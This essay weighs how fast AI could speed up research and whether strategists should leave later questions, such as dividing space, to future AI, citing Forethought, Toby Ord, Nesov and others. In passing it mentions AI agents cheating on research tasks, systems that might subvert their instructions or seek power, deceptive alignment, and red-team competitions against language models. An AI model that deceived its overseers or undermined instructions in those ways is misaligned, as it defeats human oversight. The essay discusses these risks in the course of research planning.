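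Growth has been similar in other fields. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose 75 per cent from 2023 to 2025. Meijer and Webster (2026) say in *An Explosion of Submissions* that submissions to their journal, *Information Polity*, have more than doubled since 2023.

Research is currently being produced faster than it can be judged, but we can't infer from the journals' figures how long that will last. Narayanan expects it to last a long time. He compares research to shipping after engines replaced oars, when crews stopped rowing and specialised in deciding where to go and how to get there. He thinks researchers will likewise spend less time building things and more time evaluating them. His group tested AI agents released over about two years and found that their accuracy had risen sharply, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points, so people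 still need to check their work.

In the same AI as Normal Technology talk, however, he calls automated peer review a trap, because people who adopted it would give AI systems control over the direction of research. That is a reason for people to keep doing peer review, but it does not show that AI would do it badly, and a company or government in a hurry might decide to automate it anyway.

### Acemoglu and Amodei on the next ten years

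Agrawal and colleagues show how widely forecasts differ by quoting Daron Acemoglu, an economist, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55 per cent over ten years. He left out any revolution in science because such large advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". Amodei wrote in the same year that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and would then fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

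Acemoglu's and Amodei's forecasts conflict less directly than they appear to. Acemoglu excluded AI's effects on science from his estimate of 0.55 per cent, and Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. If it arrived in 2032, Acemoglu's forecast for his ten years and Amodei's for the next ten could both be right.

Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up, so it fails if more than a tenth of medical research keeps its old pace and yields no more than before. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. AI would have to shorten the trials, or choose treatments so well that far fewer trials fail. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that the heads of AI companies raise money on bullish forecasts. Jones earlier considered what would follow if AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year, but he has become more cautious. In his recent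 model with Tonetti, growth accelerates, but output is only 4 per cent above its old path after 20 years and 19 per cent above it after 40.

### Whether philosophy escapes the bottlenecks

Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy could move faster than the empirical sciences. Once there are vast numbers of capable AI systems, he expects work in the physical world to hold up most research, and philosophers do very little such work. His example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a very good predictor has already guessed your choice, which nobody needs a clinical trial to study. Briggs's scheme seems to support this argument, since the slow part of adjudication is collecting new data.

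But new data also help settle arguments. Two rival theories of how to divide the resources of space could both be coherent, and an AI system might find no gaps in either. Bentham's Bulldog grants that careful reasoning might only make a thinker's beliefs consistent, without correcting mistaken starting points. No experiment will reveal those mistakes, so people have to keep reading and thinking.

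Suppose AI gives the researcher with two free years 300 competent papers on space governance, and she needs a day to judge each one. Judging them all would take more than a working year, so she would want a way to pick out the best 20. In philosophy, people usually go by the author and the journal. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) argues that a text's having been written by a human expert is evidence that its view deserves thought, and that an identical text from a language model would provide less evidence. Publication in a journal adds further evidence, because expert referees have judged the paper. Briggs makes nearly the same point about papers written in an afternoon.

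AI-written submissions have started to strain philosophy journals, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Kenny Easwaran, a journal editor, wrote in a comment on the Daily Nous post *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* that he had received "a bunch of these papers". Daily Nous also reported that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that an AI had largely written and then decided to prohibit AI-authored work.

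Richardson (2026), in *The human struggle can no longer be the point of research*, thinks academics who resist AI-written work are protecting their profession. He argues that it doesn't matter how someone produced a contribution if it is sound and well grounded, and that a researcher who signs a paper answers for it whatever tools she used. Holding her responsible would keep the author's name useful as a signal. But she can't honestly vouch for a philosophical argument until she has read it closely and thought of the objections, which was the slow part even before AI.

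Agreement is slower still. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that philosophers are far from converging on the hardest questions and that AI systems probably won't converge either. How much this matters depends on what people want the answer for. Someone curious about Newcomb's problem only has to convince herself, but governments that want to divide resources in space need many people to accept the result. They will have to persuade, negotiate and perhaps vote, which will take about as long as usual. If the purpose of philosophy is human understanding, as Thurston thought it was in mathematics, it can go no faster than people learn. Bentham's Bulldog is sympathetic to letting AI systems make important decisions. Systems that acted on their own philosophical conclusions would avoid all these delays, but people would have to trust conclusions they had not checked.

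To prove that human bottlenecks will hold back conceptual work, the critics would have to show that the human share of the work stays large as AI improves. They could give experts the best available AI help and measure how long they take to reach a considered judgment on a new argument. If that time hardly falls from one generation of AI to the next, people do limit how fast conceptual work can go. Narayanan and Kapoor would also need better evidence that a large increase in papers slows a field down, perhaps from comparing similar fields in which output rose at different times.

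Those who expect rapid progress would need evidence other than the number of papers. They might show that specialists who use AI give up bad arguments sooner, or that officials make different decisions because of AI-assisted work and later still think those decisions were right. They could also ask an AI system to judge a set of new arguments, keep its verdicts secret, and see how many of those verdicts experts reach on their own after years of debate.

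## The case for leaving later questions to later AI

If AI is going to do most research, people who work on long-range strategy could leave many of their questions for later. Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case for this in *Which questions can't we punt?* (February 2026). They argue that strategists have more open questions about AI than they have time for, and that AI help and growing human attention to the subject will at some point give humanity far more capacity to work on them. Research done today could then turn out to be worth a small fraction of what it now seems worth, unless it is useful before that point or makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better. So strategists should prioritize the decisions that people have to make before the help arrives.

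The loss could be large. If 200 people worked on strategy full time and AI then raised capacity a hundredfold, the total would be 20,000 researcher-years a year. With 1 per cent of that capacity, work on space governance would match the two years' work of the researcher from the opening example in under four days. This assumes that the AI work is as good as hers, which many critics doubt.

Vaintrob and her co-authors argue against a habit they call "big things first", which is to think about the whole future and work on whatever will matter most in the end. They think this habit is sometimes useful, as is following one's curiosity. But they don't accept that a question deserves work now just because it is important and few people study it, since it may be far easier to answer in ten years.

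### When waiting costs nothing

A simple inequality gives the condition for postponing. Let *a* be the time until AI research help arrives, *d* the time the research will take with that help, and *u* the time until somebody has to use the answer. Having the answer early gains nothing if

a + d ≤ u

Suppose AI help arrives in five years and then takes about a month, or 0.1 years, to do the researcher's job. If nobody has to divide the resources of space for 20 years, the left side is 5.1 and the right side is 20, so she can leave the question of how to divide them for later. Officials who must prepare courts and ministries for next year cannot wait, because their *u* is only 1.

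The benefit of waiting comes from what she does with the two years instead. If every other question open to her could wait too, she would lose nothing by working on space. Early work is also worth less because research that takes little effort attracts more people, so somebody else would probably have answered the question even if she had never thought of it.

Nobody knows *a* or *u*. If Forethought's range for the early period is right (1.5 to 15 years, with five as the central guess), a hundredfold rise in strategic research capacity could come as soon as August 2027 or as late as 2041. For a decision due in 2036, the inequality holds if the period lasts 1.5 or five years, but not if it lasts 15.

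The dates of the advice and the decision may also move together. If people can reach other stars only after AI has transformed industry, slow AI progress will delay the decision about who owns those stars by about as much as it delays the advice. The advice could then arrive before the decision at almost any speed of AI progress. It is less safe to assume this for decisions whose deadlines have nothing to do with AI, such as the expiry of a treaty.

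### What Forethought would keep

How much happens within the early period depends on the order in which AI systems gain their abilities. If they learn strategy only after they have changed industry and government, people will have to handle most of the upheaval with little AI advice. Whatever the order, *Which questions can't we punt?* predicts that the period will end before superintelligence arrives, unless AI progress is extremely abrupt.

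A companion piece, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, shows how the order in which AI's effects arrive changes which questions to work on now. On one path, AI speeds up its own development while the rest of the world stays much as it is. It is then especially important to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to prepare a coordinated slowdown. Preparation for most other changes can wait for superintelligent AI. On another path, AI transforms the economy first, and by the time developers build human-level systems, AI is a far bigger political issue than it is today. Someone who studies how AI affects parliaments could leave much of her work for later on the first path but not on the second.

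Vaintrob and her co-authors would therefore put considerable effort into learning what the early period will be like. They want to know which AI abilities will come first, whether a few companies will dominate the industry, and which institutions will fall behind. They also want people to look for dangers that could arise before superintelligence, including coups, engineered diseases and AI systems that seek power. Work on constitutional checks and balances, for example, cannot wait. A check that works only because officials can refuse an order may fail once AI does their jobs, and people have to predict that failure to prevent it.

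They would look no further ahead than a "foresight horizon", perhaps the point when the world economy has grown a hundredfold. They doubt that anyone can reliably choose a good distant future and reason backwards to what people should do now, across several eras that each have an enormous range of options. They would rather identify a few conditions that make later progress likely to go well, such as widely shared power, and find out which early choices will be hard to reverse.

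They also ask which uses of AI people should speed up or slow down, since the order of the early changes may be among the things people can influence most. Their last group of questions is about basic concepts, which AI may be slow to learn how to develop.

For later-stage topics they reverse the usual burden of proof. A strategist should assume that a question can wait until she finds a particular reason to think it can't. Their verdicts split most topics in two:

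| Topic | Leave for later | Study now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI | Rules for weaker AI, and what legal systems do that people will still need |
| Aligning superintelligence | Plans that place superintelligence in a world like today's, or that assume unlimited intelligence | Misalignment in earlier systems, and what shapes the systems that developers build |
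| Coups that need very strong AI | Direct defences against them | Nearer-term coups, and precedents or coalitions that could matter later |
| Space | How to divide galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts, coalitions and some scoping work |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly what aims would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal | When systems able to make deals will appear |
| AI welfare | Which ways of deploying systems are good for them | When systems might matter morally, and provisional protections |
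| Acausal trade | Detailed arguments about how to act on it | Its foundations, and cases where it could matter early |

Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate but who each reason about what the other will choose. Vaintrob and her co-authors are tentatively sceptical that detailed arguments about it will affect what people do in the early period. They also doubt the value of legal design work now, because legal systems of the present kind may not survive the arrival of superintelligence. A design made today might therefore never be needed. If one is needed, later lawyers will have AI help and will know much more about the systems they have to regulate.

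The verdicts allow exceptions. Working directly on strong superintelligence could be reasonable for someone with a different view of how AI will develop. It is nearly always worth asking whether a late-stage problem might arrive early. Even when a question seems able to wait, they recommend spending a little time on a first answer in case it can't.

One reader of the post agreed that the detailed questions about AI welfare could wait but thought the topic deserved more work now. Companies and the public are forming habits in how they treat AI systems, and bad habits may be hard to change later, so this reader wanted to establish good practices while that was still easy. The table's provisional protections already allow for some of this, so the disagreement seems mainly about how much effort the topic deserves now.

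A single verdict on a whole topic can mislead, as space governance shows. In October 2026 Forethought published an article by Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse on whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of outer space. In a Forethought podcast the following month, Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to exclude its rivals. If it could, governments might have to settle some questions about access to orbit within a few years, whether or not AI could advise them by then. The question of how to share out distant galaxies could still wait. A researcher planning to work on space governance should therefore apply the inequality to each question separately.

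### How far to discount a question that may wait

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to the post with a calculation. He agreed that the argument works if people know for certain which topics will receive more than a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the answers. But they don't know this. A company may have a burst of AI progress without using its systems for strategy, AI may be slow to learn the kind of thinking a topic requires, or people may need the answer sooner than they expected.

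Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of making today's work on a topic redundant, which cuts the work's value to 1 per cent of what it would otherwise be, and a 50 per cent chance of providing no appreciable help. The work's expected value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about half the original. With a 90 per cent chance of redundancy, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11 per cent, which Ord rounds to a tenfold cut. Halving a topic's value often won't change what someone should work on, because the best project on one topic is quite often more than twice as good as the best project on another. Ord concludes that people should treat timing as one factor among several rather than use it to rule topics out.

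He also considers how a whole community should divide its effort, assuming that research has logarithmic returns. This means that each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same amount of value, so going from one researcher-year to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. Let *x* be the researcher-years spent on a topic, *w* its importance and *p* the chance that AI makes the work redundant. If redundant work is worth nothing, the expected value of the work on each topic is

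w (1 − p) ln x

and one more researcher-year adds w(1 − p)/x. The best division makes this the same for every topic, because otherwise the community could gain by moving a year from one to another. Each topic should therefore receive work in proportion to w(1 − p).

Take two equally important topics, one with a 10 per cent chance of redundancy and the other with a 90 per cent chance. They should receive effort in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so out of 100 researcher-years the first gets 90 and the second gets 10. If the second is five times as important, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.5, and the split is about 64 to 36. The results change a good deal with the chance of redundancy:

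| Chance that AI makes the later topic redundant | Its share of 100 years if equally important | Its share if five times as important |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 74 |
| 90% | 10 | 36 |
| 99% | 1 | 5 |

Ord thinks calculations like these support more work on late-stage topics than the small hedge Forethought recommends. They do at 90 per cent, but at 99 per cent the right amount of work is close to what Forethought's low-effort first answer would take.

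A strategist who wants to use Ord's argument has to know how much work her topic has already had, because the figures in the table include past work. Suppose researchers have already spent 20 years on the later topic and none on the earlier one, and have 100 more to allocate. If the topics are equally important and the later one has a 90 per cent chance of redundancy, it should get 12 of the 120 years in total. It has already had 20, so all the new work should go to the earlier topic. If the later topic is five times as important, it should get about 43 of the 120 years, which means 23 of the 100 new years.

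Ord points out that, for simplicity, he considers only two cases: no AI help and an overwhelming amount. Adding a middle case need not change much. Under logarithmic returns, if AI later does as much work on a topic as people have done, an extra human year on it loses half its value. If no help, that much help and a hundred times as much are equally likely, the extra year still keeps about half its value on average.

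### Planning for a world without AI help

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's mathematics but thought it left out an important way the work itself should change. If work on a late topic will matter only where AI help fails to arrive, people should plan the work for that situation, not just discount the value of the usual project. A researcher studying space governance in case AI help fails to arrive might write a short set of principles that diplomats without AI advisers could use with little expert support. She would have less reason to collect material for later AI systems to analyse.

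She would also need to know how much good her work could do in a world where AI help failed to arrive. Suppose it would do three times as much good there as Ord's calculation assumes, perhaps because few other people would have worked on the problem. At a 90 per cent chance of redundancy, it would keep about 30 per cent of its original value instead of 10. But officials in that world might ignore advice of any kind, and her work might then do very little. Cotton-Barratt expects worlds without timely AI help to go significantly worse, but he is unsure whether people have more influence in those worlds or in the ones where help arrives in time. He adds that people may be able to make timely help more likely.

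Ord agreed that planning for the right situation is technically correct. He found this fairly easy once a project has begun, because the researcher can imagine that advanced AI advice won't come. He found it harder when she is still choosing a topic, and he wasn't sure that planning this way would change the results of the simpler calculation.

They also disagreed about how confident anyone can be that AI will do the work in time. Cotton-Barratt thinks a chance above 90 per cent is often reasonable. He argues that if technology advances enormously, some things people eventually want to do will be much harder than others. By the time people can do the hard ones, the easier ones will have been possible for a long time, and he thinks it is safe to bet that somebody will have done them. Similarly, he says, people before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that humanity would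 be much better able to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

Ord thinks we can be that confident about some questions, but not many. AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. Outside researchers may not have access to the best systems. People may also need an analysis well before the decision, so that others have time to get used to its ideas. Even if each of these problems independently had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 86 per cent. To keep that chance above 90 per cent, each problem's chance would have to be below about 3.4 per cent. If the same event could cause several of the problems, the chance of facing at least one would be somewhat lower.

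Cotton-Barratt's analogy works best for questions like how to divide the galaxies, because people will be able to study them long before they can act on them. Ord's doubts are more persuasive for questions that AI progress makes urgent, because the same systems could create the problem and provide the advice within a few months of each other. Cotton-Barratt suspected that he and Ord had different futures in mind, and Ord saw some truth in this. Cotton-Barratt starts from a future where strategic help arrives in time and then considers departures from it, partly because he expects strong demand for tools that provide such help. He would commit only part of the community's effort to that future, so he and Ord differ mainly over how large that part should be.

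### What past projects suggest

Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, tried to judge how often researchers get the timing wrong by asking, for each paper he had contributed to in 2024, whether it would have been better to do the work later. AI tools were making code faster to write each year, so he expected many projects to take much less effort.

He judged that three of the five papers were well timed. One described a way to steal part of a commercial language model, and researchers have to report a security flaw before somebody exploits it. Another was a long survey of problems in AI safety that researchers could use as a reference. The third presented a simple way to control whether a model refuses a request, and people working on related problems soon built on it.

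He thought the other two were mistimed. For one, he and his colleagues ran a competition in which teams attacked and defended language models. Those models were soon out of date, and he expected that a team in 2026 could do the same study with less effort and get more relevant results. The other tested AI forecasters for consistency before any good ones existed, and he thought 15 pages might have been better than the 56 they wrote. Paleka concluded that half his papers were mistimed, although he had judged only two of the five to be. All five had been accepted at research venues or seemed likely to be, so reviewers' approval was little help in judging whether the timing was right.

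The audit is weak evidence because it covers only five papers, judged by one of their own authors when he already knew which had been useful. The papers were also mostly technical. Paleka suggests assuming that a project's coding time halves each year, so 40 weeks of coding today would take 10 weeks in two years. But an essay on space governance needs almost no coding, and he says AI had been improving more slowly at generating ideas. The audit shows how much postponing can save once AI does the slow part of a job, but it doesn't show when AI will do the slow part of conceptual research.

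Paleka also counts the skills a researcher gains as a reason to do some work now. One of the post's readers similarly argued that people who have tried to answer a question that can wait know better what a good answer looks like, much as a manager finds it easier to hire for a job she has done herself. The same reader wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all, or focus instead on making the handover of strategy to AI go well. If a good handover depends on experience of doing research, the two plans may not differ much.

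Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written a dozen years before his exchange with Cotton-Barratt, gave a more general account of when people should do such work. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. His main reason for delay was "nearsightedness". The further off a threat is, the less people know about its form, so they are more likely to work on the wrong part of it or on something that others will solve anyway. Specific research done early might therefore be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Ord mentioned better tools as one of several reasons to wait, whereas Forethought's main reason is help from AI, and nearsightedness is a supporting one.

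Ord also described work that is worth more when people do it early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting its course sooner prevents more wasted effort. Training is useful for longer when it comes near the start of a career. Growth can compound, so an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of later work. He thought such early work could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. He was less sure about "serial depth", his term for research whose stages must be done in order, so that adding researchers can't speed it up very much. If a theory of space governance needed ten rounds of argument, each building on the last, a hundred times as many researchers would not finish it in a hundredth of the time.

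Some of what has happened since fits his account. In 2014 the median expert in a survey he cited gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The language models that now dominate the field did not yet exist, so anyone who designed safety methods for a particular kind of AI system would probably have chosen the wrong kind. Efforts to build new fields did better. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls that about ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But people tend to remember the new fields that succeeded, and a fair test of Ord's advice would include the ones that failed.

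### Work with a fixed lead time

Forethought's argument applies to strategy, which consists almost entirely of thinking. Much of the preparation for advanced AI involves other things, and it can take years however good the thinking is. One reader gave the example of monitoring for and defending against dangerous biological agents. Let *b* be the time people need to put an answer into practice. The condition for waiting becomes

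a + d + b ≤ u

Suppose that in eight years a government will need a network to detect engineered diseases, and that the network takes four years to build. If the government waits five years for AI help, and the AI designs the network in 0.1 years, the network will be ready after 9.1 years, more than a year too late. Waiting would look safe if the government counted only the time until the design was finished, which would be nearly three years before the deadline. The government can still leave details such as the choice of the best detector for later, as long as it decides in time that it wants a network and starts in time on the parts that take longest.

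Building a coalition has a similar lead time, because people have to meet, learn to trust one another and agree on what they want. Vaintrob and her co-authors warn against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to AI advice on strategy, and they expect coalitions from the early period to keep some influence afterwards. The table therefore lists coalitions even under space and very strong AI, where most of the detailed research can wait. AI could speed up part of the work, such as drafting proposals, but it won't make a legislature that meets twice a year meet more often.

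In *Broad Timelines* Ord lists other projects that pay off only after several years, including founding an organisation, completing a doctorate and climbing the ranks of a government department. Whether they are worth starting depends on how soon transformative AI arrives, by which he means, roughly, AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. This may happen before or after Forethought's early period ends. Ord's median date is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. A student who begins a five-year doctorate today would finish too late if it arrives in 3 years, but with decades to spare if it takes 100. Ord therefore wants a community to spread its effort over projects of different lengths.

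The researcher with two free years also has to allow for lead time, because governments would need to negotiate over any proposal for dividing the resources of space. If the negotiations took ten years, her question would still pass the test, since 5 + 0.1 + 10 is 15.1 and the deadline is 20 years away. But the margin would shrink from almost 15 years to just under five, and if AI help took ten years to arrive instead of five, waiting for it would make the answer slightly too late.

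## The case for human work on foundations now

Some researchers expect later AI to need a good deal of direction, which people can give only on subjects they already partly understand. If so, the prospect of AI labour makes some slow theoretical work more valuable, even work that nobody could finish in time without AI. People who postpone a question assume that later AI will answer it without much human help.

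### Unfinished research as instructions for AI

Vladimir Nesov (2025) makes this argument about alignment in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. His main examples are decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and agent foundations, which studies what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. People working without AI might need decades to develop a practical safety technique from either field, so anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years could conclude that starting is pointless.

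Nesov replies that research can be useful long before it is finished. Once AIs are capable researchers, it will be easier to direct them towards a line of research that people have already described. Even a very incomplete theory can serve as instructions. Without one, people have to leave more of the decision about what to work on to the AI's judgement.

Ord argues for early work because AI help might not come in time, so his argument weakens as timely help becomes more certain. Nesov's argument holds even if AIs that can do research are sure to arrive soon.

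A researcher with two free years could use them to work out what should count as a claimant when space is divided. If people can copy minds, giving every mind an equal share would reward whoever made the most copies. She might not find a good definition in two years, but her notes on why the obvious ones fail would give an AI system a starting point and help people notice if it adopted one of them.

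Her notes help only if somebody gives them to a capable system. Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on Nesov's post, pointed out that the leaders of AI companies may decide what their AI agents study, so theorists need to make their ideas credible to those leaders. John Wentworth replied that the leaders hardly matter as long as one company keeps selling access to models nearly as good as its best, because outsiders can then use AI on whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies whose AI speeds up research may keep most of their computing power for themselves. Ruthenis added that companies might withdraw dangerous models from public use. He also said that if progress accelerated, a model 90 days behind the best might be far weaker.

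### Whether human and AI work add or multiply

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel describes two simple models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, a problem takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct AI systems as a professor supervises graduate students, and those who understand the subject better get more good research from the systems.

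Let *H* be human work and *A* be AI work, with today's human work equal to 1. Suppose that AI later supplies 100 times that amount, so *A* is 100. The table also includes a model in between, with exponents chosen only for illustration.

| Model | Output with today's human work | Output with twice as much | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: *H* + *A* | 101 | 102 | 1% |
| In between: *H*^0.3 × *A*^0.7 | 25.1 | 30.9 | 23% |
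| Multiplicative: *H* × *A* | 100 | 200 | 100% |

One person can rarely double what a field understands. If a subject has already received 100 researcher-years of work, two more years add 2 per cent. In the multiplicative model, with the multiplier *A* at 100, those two years add 200 researcher-years of output, compared with two in the additive model. Gietelink Oldenziel sets the multiplier at ten, which would reduce the 200 to 20, but he does not derive this figure and calls both models highly simplified.

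Taken literally, the multiplicative model implies that AI would produce nothing without human work, which can't be right for a system that can do everything an expert does. The additive model wrongly implies that every hour of AI work is useful, even if nobody can tell the good results from the bad. Which model is closer to the truth depends on how much supervision AI needs, and for how long.

Current systems seem to need a lot of human guidance. A commenter on the *Additive versus Multiplicative model* post finds language models useful only for questions whose answers he almost knows, because they usually give several convincing wrong answers before a right one. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda from 2026, predicts that human attention and decision-making will become scarce as AI agents do more research. The problem is worst in exploratory work, where no test shows whether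 the agents are on course and one unnoticed error can invalidate all the work that builds on it. The evidence is anecdotal, but researchers who manage only a handful of agents already report trouble keeping track of them and noticing when they cheat.

If supervision is the bottleneck, though, people could work on supervision itself. One person who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel favoured improving scalable oversight, so that people can safely use stronger systems on every problem, over studying one problem in order to direct AI on it later. Suppose ten fields of equal size all rely on AI. Doubling human understanding in one of them raises total output by 10 per cent. An oversight method that makes AI 10 per cent more productive in all ten has the same effect, and may be much easier to achieve.

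Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can say whether an oversight method has made a stronger model as safe as a weaker one, because there is no scientific way to estimate the chance of catastrophe from either. He thinks that comparison requires fundamental theory. His critic was content to ask whether a company's safety team would be equally worried by both plans. Companies can already make this kind of judgement, but it is only as good as the team's understanding, which is part of what Gietelink Oldenziel wants to improve.

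### Work that lets AI do other work

Even in the multiplicative model, people have to choose which foundations to work on. Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to choose while questioning the timing of his own experiments. He worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and on detecting when a model behaves normally for abnormal internal reasons. He thought future AI could do much of this work, and that people might not need the results to use the first such systems safely. If both were true, he should leave the work until those systems could help with it.

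He would have safety researchers work instead on reliable methods for using early systems safely, or on important problems that AI will be slow to help with. Among those problems, the ideal task is one that people can't safely leave to AI but that lets AI do further work once it is done. His example is defining a good explanation of a model's behaviour. AI may be poor at choosing the definition, but once people have a suitable one, AI can search for explanations that meet it.

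Causal scrubbing, one of the methods he mentions, shows how conceptual research can turn later questions into checkable ones. An explanation implies that some of the activity inside a model makes no difference to a given result. Researchers replace that activity with activity from other inputs and see whether the model still behaves the same way. If its behaviour changes, the explanation has left something out. People had to argue about whether this was the right test, but a computer can now run it thousands of times.

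Jenner cautioned that good definitions are hard to find without experiments, so theorists may need to run some now even if AI could do them more easily later. He thought they would choose different experiments from someone who wanted the results for their own sake. He also didn't much trust his own forecasts of what AI would automate first. He therefore suggested that the field shift some of its effort but keep a mix of projects not extremely different from the one it would choose if it ignored automation.

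*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) makes more definite forecasts. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He thought it would help much less with formalization, turning a vague worry into a precise question. One example is defining deceptive alignment (roughly, a model pretending to share its trainers' aims) precisely enough that researchers could be confident a test for it measured the right thing. He says AI can suggest 20 definitions, but people still have to judge which one captures the worry. He expected AI to improve formalization by roughly a factor of two, with no sudden advance for 18 months, until about September 2027.

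Africa concludes that funders should stop paying people to carry out well-specified work and instead fund researchers who are good at choosing questions. He reports that three of his group's five research agendas explicitly lack the precise questions they need. But he admits that there is hardly any quantitative evidence on how well AI formalizes problems, and 18 months is short compared with the careers he wants funded.

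### New concepts may come last

Forethought has a similar reason for exempting foundational questions from its advice to wait: AI may master research within a fixed ontology before it can devise a good new one. People would then have an enormous amount of AI labour limited to the concepts they gave it. If those concepts were poor, AI would produce thorough answers to badly framed questions. In space governance, it might calculate exact shares for a billion claimants without settling whether a copied mind should count as a new claimant.

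The exemption covers questions such as which AI systems people should regard as entities and which as tools. Better concepts could also help with problems that will arise before AI can assist much, because the concepts people use now fit less well as AI advances. For example, lawyers who study checks and balances may need a word for an AI system that is neither an official nor a tool.

Some of these questions may also have serial depth, Ord's term for work whose steps must come in order. Forethought gives the example of how beings of vastly different sizes and abilities could live together, which may not matter in practice until much later but could need new theory first. *a note about differential technological development* claims more generally that serial work is the bottleneck in alignment. Serial depth is a good reason to start early if people have to do the steps, but a weaker one if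 AI can do them, because AI systems may be faster than people as well as more numerous. A system that worked 50 times as fast as a person would finish ten one-year steps in about ten weeks.

Researchers disagree about how much strategy depends on new concepts. One argued online that the early case for expecting AI to take over the world was so influential because it came with a set of linked new concepts, whereas the argument that we may live in a computer simulation has had little effect because people still describe everything inside the simulation in the old terms. Another replied that people can understand the danger of a takeover without special concepts: AI will be much cleverer than humans, will want different things, and so will try to seize power. But he accepted that concepts help technical researchers reduce the danger. Work on foundations may therefore matter more for solving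 a problem than for noticing it.

### Planning for the cases where skill still matters

*Some Thoughts on AI and Research* (Isaiah Andrews, 2026) offers practical advice to students who must choose what to learn before they know what AI will be able to do. Andrews is an economics professor at MIT and wrote the note in April for his doctoral students, most of whom work on econometrics, the statistical methods of economics. He considers three cases. AI may eventually do all intellectual work better than people. It may become excellent at things it now does passably, such as coding, writing and proofs, but remain worse than a good researcher at other things. Or it may level off modestly above its present ability, which he finds implausible.

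If AI does everything better than people, no skill a student learns now will have much value, so that case gives her no reason to prefer one skill to another. She should choose skills for the cases in which they still matter. Cotton-Barratt reasoned similarly about planning for a world where AI help doesn't arrive.

Even if a student chooses a skill without considering the possibility that AI will do everything better, that possibility still affects whether she should study at all. Suppose training is worth 10 units to her if skills keep their value and nothing if they don't, while a job that pays well now is worth 4 either way. Training is then the better choice only if the chance that AI does everything better is below 60 per cent. Andrews avoids this question by assuming that his students want to finish their degrees.

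He thinks AI is currently bad at judgement and at choosing problems, though one model is already substantially better than he is at proofs in convex analysis, a branch of mathematics. If that pattern continued, the rewards for choosing good problems would be high, and students would need enough expertise to find mistakes in plausible AI output. He also advises students to attend at least one lunch talk and one seminar on applied research every week from their third year, to learn what problems economists have now. Jenner is similarly cautious about theory in a vacuum.

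Andrews's note supports human work on foundations only indirectly, because he is giving career advice, and a skill can pay well without helping a field much.

### If AI can rebuild the foundations

Early work on foundations loses most of its value if AI can quickly do the same work. If a researcher spends two years defining a claimant and an AI system can later do it in a week, the early work saves later researchers only that week. This objection applies less to research on ageing, which one commenter on Nesov's post mentioned. Much of that research consists of collecting data over decades, and a later AI can't go back and measure people in 2026.

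Her work would save more time if AI could produce a good definition faster than people could recognise one. Someone who already knew why most candidate definitions failed could choose among them much sooner.

Nesov's argument also applies only to a limited range of AI systems. People would have little need to direct a system they could trust to choose good lines of research. If a system was likely to subvert its instructions, as another commenter expected, a better agenda would not make it safe. Human agendas are most useful for a system that can develop a theory and will do so honestly, but is still worse than people at choosing which one. Nobody knows how long AI will stay in that range, or whether it will reach it at all.

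Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but thought that short timelines made such work about ten times less useful. Ord's calculation for a topic with a 90 per cent chance of redundancy gives the same reduction, though neither figure is a measurement. His main point was that theorists could spend their time on other things, such as testing the safety of existing models or working on policy. He also suspected that theorists like Nesov's argument because it lets them carry on as before.

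He also worried that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas. If eighteenth-century chemists had been able to give AI their unfinished work on phlogiston, it might have measured the substance's supposed weight in a thousand materials. In the multiplicative model, AI multiplies misunderstandings as well as insights. Charbel-Raphaël would rather give later AI less but better guidance, perhaps about how to do research and check it.

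It may be hard to tell good guidance from bad, which is a problem for the whole position. One reader of Forethought's post was sceptical of foundational work because it seemed the slowest kind to do and the hardest to evaluate. A critic of agent foundations compared it to string theory because both fields study things that researchers can't test, which in agent foundations are idealised superintelligent systems. Without a reliable way to score such work, AI developers may well struggle to train AI to do it, which would leave it to people for longer. But without one, a theorist could also spend two years on a useless definition and not find out.

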